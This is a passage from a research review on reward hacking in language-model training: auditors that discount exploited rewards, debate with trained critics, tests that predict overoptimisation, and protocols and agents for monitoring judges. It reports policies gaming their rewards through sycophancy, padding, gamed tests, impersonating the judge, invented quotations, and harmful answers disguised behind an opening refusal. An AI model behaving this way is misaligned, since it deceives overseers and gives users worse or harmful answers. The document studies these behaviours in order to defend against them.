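Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model frozen and train a second model to discount its scores. They begin with a contest between a *hacker* and an *auditor*. The hacker is a policy that earns reward for getting high scores and evading the auditor. The auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability *A* that a response is genuine. The researchers then freeze the auditor and train the real policy on a reduced reward:

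$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

γ sets how severe the reduction is. With γ = 2, a response that scores 10 keeps 8.1 points if the auditor's estimate is 0.9, but only 0.4 points if the estimate is 0.2. The formula needs positive scores, since multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

The auditor learns what genuine responses look like from the preferred responses in the original data, which the researchers also checked with task-specific measures. Its examples of exploits come from the hacker. A response counts as one if it scores higher than the preferred response but its activations don't differ from the rejected response's in the way the preferred response's do. The auditor therefore doesn't need verdicts from another AI judge, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o graded some of the final results.

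The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The "retrained reward model" learned from the hacker's responses but had no auditor, so comparing against it helps separate the auditor's contribution from that of the new data.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward model | Retrained reward model | With auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
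| Average length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that gamed their tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The policy trained with the auditor also passed more held-out programming tests than the one trained on the original reward (38.4% against 37.1%). Among high-scoring responses, genuine ones kept about 80% of their reward, while exploits kept 5–7%.

Beigi and colleagues describe a retrained reward model as a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around, whereas the auditor checks every response during training. But the auditor is also frozen while the policy trains, so the policy might eventually get around it too. Beigi and colleagues argue that an auditor trained against a hacker can withstand the weaker pressure of ordinary training. Testing that claim would require longer training runs.

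An auditor also does poorly on exploits unlike those it was trained on. One trained on sycophancy detected excessive length fairly well, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from test-gaming was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62. The method needs access to the reward model's activations, which a company's API normally doesn't provide, and it may miss problems that originate in the preference data.

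### Training with a critic

Debate is a way to help the judge without changing it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue before a judge, each trying to win. A judge that cannot find a mistake alone may still recognise it when one system points it out in the other's argument.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early success in improving a judge's accuracy by training debaters to argue for assigned answers to reading comprehension questions. Adding a critic without training it is less reliable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that an untrained critic improved weak judges' macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five settings and gave no benefit in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at distinguishing correct answers from wrong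 ones and the judge checked its claims instead of repeating them.

The paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), tests whether debate can reduce reward hacking. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. Training on each problem worked as follows:

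1. The policy, in a role called Alice, reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. The same policy, in a role called Bob, reads the solution and writes a critique within a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times, and Alice's reward *r* is the share of verdicts in Alice's favour.
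4. Bob's reward is 1 − *r*, so Bob gains whenever the judge rejects the solution.
5. Training updates the shared model from both roles.

In the baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only Alice's first response at deployment, since Bob is there to improve the training reward.

The researchers measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

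$$\text{MCC} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{a\,(1-a)}}$$

TPR and FPR are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, *c* is the share of all answers that are correct, and *a* is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.61. If the policy learns to write wrong answers so convincing that the judge accepts 24 of the 30, the MCC falls to 0.14. Accuracy falls only from 84% to 69%, about what the judge would get by accepting every answer.

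In the baseline runs, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the policy's accuracy peaked and then declined. With debate, the MCC held up for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. On held-out problems, peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers.

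Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more useful than the two extra points. Without an answer key, developers cannot tell which checkpoint is best, so they benefit from a method whose later checkpoints stay good.

The size of the gain is less certain than the change in the curves. The comparison used three baseline runs, four debate runs with varying word limits and prompts, and one run with the correct answers. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

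The baseline policy's main exploit was to add commentary that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of its responses did this by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, Alice did not develop the same habits, but she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

The model's ability to exploit the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than its mathematical skill did. The gap between training and held-out rewards was smaller when an AI judge gave the reward than when the reward was based on the correct answers, and this difference was larger when the researchers used only a fifth of the data. They suggest that the same judge error may work on every question, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. This agrees with Li, Pandey and Chen's finding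 that a flaw spreads more easily when it is the same for every problem.

### How the critic exploits the judge

Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Bob still used bold text, capital letters and claims of catastrophic errors. Late in training, Bob rarely conceded that a solution was correct, even when the prompt asked for honest confirmation.

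Kenton and colleagues think a critic will hack the judge unless developers restrict it. But a critic limited to 150 words may not be able to explain a subtle mistake. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob, the critic, to a defence attorney, who argues a case regardless of guilt. They can accept misleading critiques if Alice's solutions improve, but they want to reduce this kind of hacking in future work.

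Misleading critiques don't necessarily ruin Alice's training, because Alice learns from differences between rewards. Suppose two correct solutions would get 0.9 each and two wrong ones 0.4 each. If Bob's exaggerations lower every reward by 0.3, the correct solutions still lead by 0.5. If they lead the judge to reject everything, all four solutions get zero and Alice learns nothing from the problem. Exaggeration does more harm when it lowers the rewards for correct solutions more than those for wrong ones.

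When the researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the policies exploited it sooner. With the weakened judge, letting Alice reply to Bob's critique raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique. The reply made no difference with the normal judge. The arguments were poor. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions, and Alice answered with capital letters and accusations.

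Bob's ability may not be the main limit. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers trained it on correct answers, but progress was slow when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may rarely change them.

Simpler ways to help the judge failed. Asking it to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking than asking it to grade one. Having Alice write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then declined faster.

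### Conflicting results on debate

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic on maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and recognise correct solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The Gemini model could still improve a lot at both solving problems and criticising solutions. A critic that can't get much better at finding mistakes may have more to gain from learning to persuade.

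This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments also used different models, problems and finetuning methods. The word limit may also matter, since DeepMind's critic, too, came to dominate without one. Both experiments indicate that a critic trained only to win will learn to mislead the judge if it can.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training by sampling 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that did best with a judge. On programming questions, selecting by the judge's score alone yielded more convincing but less accurate solutions. Adding a critique reversed the loss of accuracy, but selecting the most effective critiques had almost no further benefit.

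Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that frozen critics did no better than the baseline, and they concluded that the critic, Bob, must train alongside Alice. Their result may differ from Arcadia Alignment's because of the amount of optimisation. Arcadia Alignment selected the best of at most 20 samples for each question, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually develop a trick that works on every question. A frozen critic and a frozen judge still provide a fixed source of reward, so a long training run may produce a model that exploits both. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main experiments and does not regard its result as conclusive.

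Both groups used tasks with checkable answers. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when a question has no objective answer. For such tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose measuring progress with a more powerful judge that is kept out of training. This would work only if the same arguments didn't fool that judge too.

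## Audits before training, during it and after a change of judge

Developers can catch some problems before training a policy on a judge's verdicts. The most direct test, and the most expensive, is to train a policy with the judge and ask people whether it improved. Cheaper tests help only if they predict the result of that test.

### Which static tests predict the trained policy

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained policies using different reward models and collected human votes on them to find out which cheaper tests of reward models work. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They used each of nine reward models to score the responses and build a separate set of preference pairs. DPO on these sets gave nine policies that differed only in which reward model had labelled their data. Over six days in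 September 2024, users of Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 blind votes on the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models.

The starting model's rating was 1178, and the nine policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216. With that 44-point gap, the best policy would win about 56% of its comparisons with the worst. Four reward models, including the largest (340 billion parameters), produced policies rated slightly below the starting model, though the differences were within the margin of error.

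Frick and colleagues compared these ratings with the reward models' results on Preference Proxy Evaluations, a set of fixed tests. Some tests measure agreement with people on 16,038 pairs of responses from 20 models. Others measure how well a reward model separates right answers from wrong ones on tasks with checkable answers.

The simplest measure, the share of individual pairs on which the reward model agreed with people, was the best predictor. The researchers report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the policies' ratings. A reward model's accuracy in ranking the 20 models overall predicted almost nothing. DPO learns from individual pairs, and a reward model can misjudge many of them even when it ranks the models correctly.

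A reward model's weakest categories were more informative than its average. The correlation for accuracy reached 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of prompt each reward model handled worst. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Higher scores on RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark, were associated with lower-rated policies.

These correlations come from nine reward models, so a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tried 12 measures across 12 domains, and the highest of many measured correlations tends to overstate the true one. The models were trained with ordinary DPO, so no policy could search for the reward models' errors during training.

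One of the tests does imitate such a search. The reward model scores *K* responses to a question with a known answer and selects the highest-scoring one, with *K* rising from 1 to 32. If the share of correct selections falls as *K* grows, the reward model is selecting responses that it overrates. Many reward models showed this fall on programming tasks. But choosing the best of 32 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 2.5, so the test covers only light optimisation. It predicted the ratings of the DPO policies less well than plain agreement did, though Frick and colleagues think it may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation.

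A reinforcement learning experiment in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) supports that concern. The team trained Qwen3-8B twice with the same settings but a different reasoning judge each time. The judges had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, including the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations. The reward rose in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed.

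| | Qwen3-14B as judge | RRM-32B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy, human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right verdict for a wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Right verdict for a wrong reason, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Right verdict for a wrong reason, human preferences | 36.9% | 62.4% |
| Trained policy | Improved | Collapsed |

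The last three percentages are shares of each judge's correct verdicts. In one example, a user describes freezing during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply over the clinical one, but gives the reply's bulleted list as the reason. A judge that rewards lists is right whenever the better response has one, and training can then produce replies that contain lists but no sympathy.

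This measure showed a difference between two judges that accuracy did not show, but two judges are a small sample. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the reference reasons and also decided whether each judge's reasons matched them, which may explain why it had the lowest error rate of any judge tested. A judge's written reason may also differ from what caused its verdict.

Other studies also found that a reward model's accuracy alone is a weak guide to the resulting policy's performance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each ranking error by how much it would harm training. This weighted measure usually predicted policy performance better than accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training with reward models of 7 to 72 billion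 parameters. Training with the smallest tended to raise scores by making responses longer, while response length was much more stable with the largest. A reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily produce a better policy, and its vulnerability to hacking mattered more.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked how to build a benchmark that predicts overoptimisation. They recommend comparing responses that differ as little as possible except in correctness, so that a judge cannot succeed by preferring a style. They also recommend several comparisons per prompt and responses from many different models. But the benchmarks that tracked overoptimisation most closely were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance, possibly because a judge has to give a useful training signal as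 well as resist exploitation. For example, a policy could never exploit a judge that gave every response the same score, but it would learn nothing from that judge.

### A four-stage protocol

Static tests can miss what happens under optimisation, so a fuller audit includes a trial training run. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) develops such an audit for judges of harmful content. Its main example is Jev, a commercial decision model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability instead of text.

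Suppose Jev gives a probability *p* that a response is harmful. Its confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Developers can accept confident verdicts and send uncertain ones to a stronger, more expensive judge. This arrangement cannot catch a *confident miss*, a harmful response that Jev passes with high confidence, because the response never reaches the stronger judge.

Developers use development data to choose the question's wording, then freeze it. They set the confidence threshold at the lowest value for which the verdicts that meet it are at least 95% accurate on 100 human-labelled responses. For Jev this was 0.93, so a response passes unchecked if its probability of harm is at most 0.07.

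The next stage tests the judge offline on a larger set of human-labelled responses to see whether it tends to pass harmful responses or flag harmless ones. On one set, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one, so a policy had one kind of error to exploit. Two open safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, missed 15 and 16 of the same 30 responses. If its errors had been independent of Jev's, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed about three. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.99 cut Jev's confident misses from 11.2% of harmful responses to 1.9%, but would have sent 63% of all responses to the stronger judge instead of 19%.

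**Training with two reference judges.** The policy then trains with the candidate reward while two other judges grade its responses for measurement only. Lee and colleagues used the safety classifier Qwen3Guard as the main reference and gpt-oss-120b as the second. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B policies with GRPO for 300 steps. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the total, and the reward on them was usually 1 − *p*. On the other prompts, the reward was higher when the policy didn't refuse.

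**Human audit.** Two people label 200 responses from the last 50 steps, including many that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged.

### The share and amount of passed harm

The third stage depends on two measures. Let *N* be the number of responses to harmful prompts, *H* the number that a reference judge considers harmful, and *M* the number of those that the training judge confidently passes. Then

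$$\text{share} = \frac{M}{H}, \qquad \text{amount} = \frac{M}{N} = \text{share} \times \frac{H}{N}$$

Lee and colleagues call these the gate-pass rate and the passed-harm rate. The share can rise while the amount falls if training removes other harmful responses faster than it removes confident misses. The table converts two of their Llama runs into counts per 10,000 responses to harmful prompts, with Qwen3Guard as the reference.

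| Reward and period | Harmful | Confidently passed | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, steps 0–49 | 1,030 | 148 | 14.3% | 1.48% |
| Probability, steps 150–299 | 300 | 54 | 18.1% | 0.54% |
| Yes or no, steps 0–49 | 1,710 | 241 | 14.1% | 2.41% |
| Yes or no, steps 150–299 | 1,650 | 393 | 23.9% | 3.93% |

In the first run, confident misses fell by 64%, but other harmful responses fell by 72%, so confident misses made up a larger share of the harmful responses that remained. A developer who tracked only that share would have rejected a reward that was working. In the second run, the total number of harmful responses hardly changed, but the judge passed many more of them with high confidence. Lee and colleagues call this *escape*.

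A run passes if the 95% interval for the change in the amount lies entirely below zero, and fails if it lies entirely above. If the interval includes zero, or if the second reference judge finds a significant rise, the run goes to the human audit.

### What the protocol found

Eleven runs used Jev's probability as the reward on harmful prompts. According to Qwen3Guard, passed harm fell in all of them. It fell enough for seven runs to pass, and the other four went to human audit. Lee and colleagues audited only two of those four. They also set only the threshold rule in advance and derived the other criteria from the same experiments, so the results illustrate the protocol more than they test it.

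The yes-or-no reward failed in both of its runs, with passed harm rising by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. It used the same judge but gave 1 point if the probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Two responses with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05 therefore earned the same reward, whereas the probability reward would have given them 0.55 and 0.95. The increase in passed harm would not have shown up on an ordinary safety benchmark, because the success rate of attacks on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to 16.3% and 16.7%.

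Part of the reason may be how little the policy could learn from each step. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all eight responses earn the same reward, which happened on 92% of harmful prompts with the yes-or-no reward and 70–75% with the probability reward. Each step had about 13 harmful prompts, so roughly one was informative with the yes-or-no reward and three or four with the probability reward. Lee and colleagues also point to the larger differences between rewards within the informative groups, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which should remove most of that effect.

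The evidence against yes-or-no rewards is still narrow. Both runs used Llama, and the rise was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts. Measured with the second reference judge, there was also an overall rise in both runs, but no significant change on the health prompts.

The second reference judge was more important when WildGuard replaced Jev as the training judge. The amount of passed harm showed almost no change when measured with Qwen3Guard, but when measured with gpt-oss-120b it rose in both runs and more than doubled in one, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind the rise opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so developers using it alone would have had little sign of this exploit.

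People judged the remaining confident misses much less severely than the reference judges did. People labelled as harmful 13% of 60 responses that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe or controversial. The reference judge therefore overstated how much harm Jev let through by a factor of seven to nine.

The audit found ten confidently passed responses that people had labelled harmful. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger judge in the training experiments, caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the rest. The judges may share a severe blind spot, but the human labels were also uncertain. In each case, only one of the two annotators had labelled the response harmful, and their overall agreement was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.21), so the judges may instead have agreed with the other annotator.

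The audit also cannot show whether passed harm rose or fell during training, because people labelled responses only from the end. Runs are sent to the audit when an interval that includes zero leaves that question open. Labelling a matching sample from the first 50 steps would let developers measure the change.

A policy can pass a harm test and still be worse than its starting model in other ways. With the probability reward alone, all 15 Llama checkpoints lost to the starting model on AlpacaEval, as judged by gpt-oss-120b. Adding a helpfulness score on the other prompts raised the final win rates to 59% and 53% and kept HarmBench attack success at 3.3% or below. With the same addition, the Qwen policies lost to their starting model. Results also varied between checkpoints, so testing only one can mislead. In one Llama run that used GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on harmful prompts, attack success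 was 73% at step 100, 1.7% at step 200 and 7.7% at step 300.

### Rechecking after a judge changes

Companies update the models behind their interfaces, and an update can change a judge's blind spots. Lee and colleagues therefore say that after an update, developers should repeat the offline checks, confirm that the old threshold still gives 95% accuracy, and repeat the monitored training with the new version. If developers switch to a different judge, they should repeat all four stages.

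The researchers applied the rule when Jev moved from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0. Rescoring all 4,324 offline responses cost 14 cents. The two versions agreed on 98.2–99.3% of verdicts, depending on the dataset, and the new one had 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old one. Its confident verdicts were 97.3% accurate at the old threshold, so the researchers kept the threshold at 0.93.

Choosing the threshold again would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two of the 100 calibration responses. More verdicts would then have gone without a second check, even though the judge had barely changed. Keeping a threshold that still works avoids loosening the checks by accident.

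The monitored training costs more than rescoring but is still inexpensive at this scale. Each run took about six hours on one GPU, and runs with the probability reward cost $1.60 to $2.20 in judge calls. Developers could also rescore saved responses from late in earlier runs, which are more like the responses the judge will score in training than those in a public test set.

A judge can also need replacing because the models it judges have changed. The maths judges that Singh and colleagues finetuned on older models' answers did worse on newer models' answers. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 percentage points across nine combinations of base model and training method. Methods that only imitated good verdicts gave gains of at most 2 points, while those that also used bad verdicts, through DPO, gave at least 4.

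The retrained judges remained usable on older models' answers, where their accuracy changed by between −3.3 and +2.1 points. Developers may not need to train new judges from scratch. Singh and colleagues gave three old judges further training on newer answers. Two came within a point of judges trained on newer answers from the start, and the third fell 3.3 points short.

Developers can keep a validation judge frozen throughout a training run and replace it between runs, rescoring saved responses with the new version.

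### An agent that reads the training log

A second judge evaluates one response or one pair at a time, but some exploits are obvious only when a reader compares early responses with late ones. Wang and colleagues built an agent to make that comparison in the CHERRL runs, where they had planted a known bias in the judge. They gave the agent the prompts, responses, scores and rubrics from each training step, but not the clean score, the bonus for the planted feature or any description of the bias.

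The agent samples early and late responses and looks for a feature that has become more common. It can write small programs to count that feature at different training steps. It then reads high-scoring responses from around the time the count began to rise, and reports a step with supporting evidence. If these checks don't support any suspicion, it can finish without raising an alarm.

The table compares the version based on Qwen3.5-plus with a simpler monitor that uses the same model but reads three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The reference range covers the onsets produced by the 12 threshold combinations.

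| Dataset and rewarded feature | Reference onset (range) | Agent | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm closing | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, three-part structure | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
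| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

The specialised agent's estimate was within 16 steps of the reference onset in five runs. In the sixth it was 82 steps late but still inside the range, because the three-part structure spread gradually. Seeing the scores did not help the simple monitor. The general-purpose coding agent Claude Code found hacking in all six runs, but its onset estimates were less accurate. With Claude Opus, its errors totalled 274 steps, compared with 120 for the specialised agent.

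A run of the specialised agent cost about 5 cents, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Opus. But Wang and colleagues tested detection only on the six runs where hacking occurred, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown. Testing the agent on their two runs without hacking would have given a first indication of that rate.

The agent also had the complete log, including late responses in which the exploit was obvious. During training it would have to recognise an exploit before it became common, which is probably harder. In the warm-closing run, the agent placed the onset only seven steps from the reference but misidentified the exploit as padding with commentary. Developers who used that description to repair the judge might have fixed the wrong weakness.

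Wang and colleagues also describe a mistake that human readers could make. An earlier version, based on another model, compared little more than the first and last checkpoints. It correctly recognised hacking but dated the onset to step 631, while the reference onset was step 116. Readers who find a suspicious feature at the end of training should count how often it appears at several earlier checkpoints before deciding which ones are safe to keep.

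Google did this kind of tracking when it counted cases of hacking in the small training run it documented with Gemini 4 Argon, but those counts do not show how often the graders used for the released model were wrong.

### A combined schedule

The schedule below is an example for a 500-step GRPO run on open-ended requests. It assumes a checkpoint every 50 steps, a frozen validation judge and a second reference judge from another company. An "undeserved win" is a response that the training judge prefers to the starting model's response but a reference judge does not.

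| When | Check and sample | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Judge's agreement with people on 1,000 pairs, 200 from each of five kinds of prompt | More than ten points below rater agreement on any kind | Repair the judge or leave out those prompts |
| Before training | Exposure to known exploits, using 4,000 responses from the starting policy | At least one undeserved reward expected per step | Repair the judge |
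| 300-step pilot | Undeserved wins as a share of all responses, according to each reference judge | 95% interval for the change lies above zero, or includes it | Above: change the judge or reward. Includes: have people label early and late responses |
| Every 50 steps | Validation judge's win rate for the policy on 2,000 fixed prompts | More than three points below its best at two checkpoints in a row, with a growing gap | Stop and return to the best checkpoint |
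| Every 50 steps | People read 50 random and 20 top-scored responses | A repeated feature that does nothing for the user | Count it at earlier checkpoints and test the judge on it |
| Every 100 steps | Agent reads the log so far | Any alarm | People read responses from around the reported step |
| Steps 250 and 500 | Judge's agreement with people on 300 random pairs | More than six points below its level before training | Pause and collect new labels for the judge |
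| Any judge update | Old and new versions score 300 anchor pairs and 1,000 recent responses | More than 5% of verdicts change | Treat it as a new judge and repeat every earlier check; otherwise repeat the pilot |
| Before release | 780 blind human comparisons with the current model, on new prompts | Win rate below 53.5%, or serious objections from expert testers | Keep the current model |

An exposure limit of one leaves some margin, because policies in Lyu and colleagues' main runs exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92. With samples of 1,000 and 300 pairs, the six-point rule would detect a true fall in agreement from 80% to 70% about nine times in ten. The 5% limit on changed verdicts is a judgement based on a single case, the Jev update, which changed fewer than 2% of verdicts. The agent's alarms lead only to further reading because nobody knows how often they are false.

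The schedule needs about 2,700 human labels, including those for the anchor pairs. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per label, they would cost at least $2,700, not counting any extra raters or audit of the pilot. The validation judge would make 40,000 comparisons across ten checkpoints, since it compares each pair in both orders. At less than a cent each, those would cost under $400.
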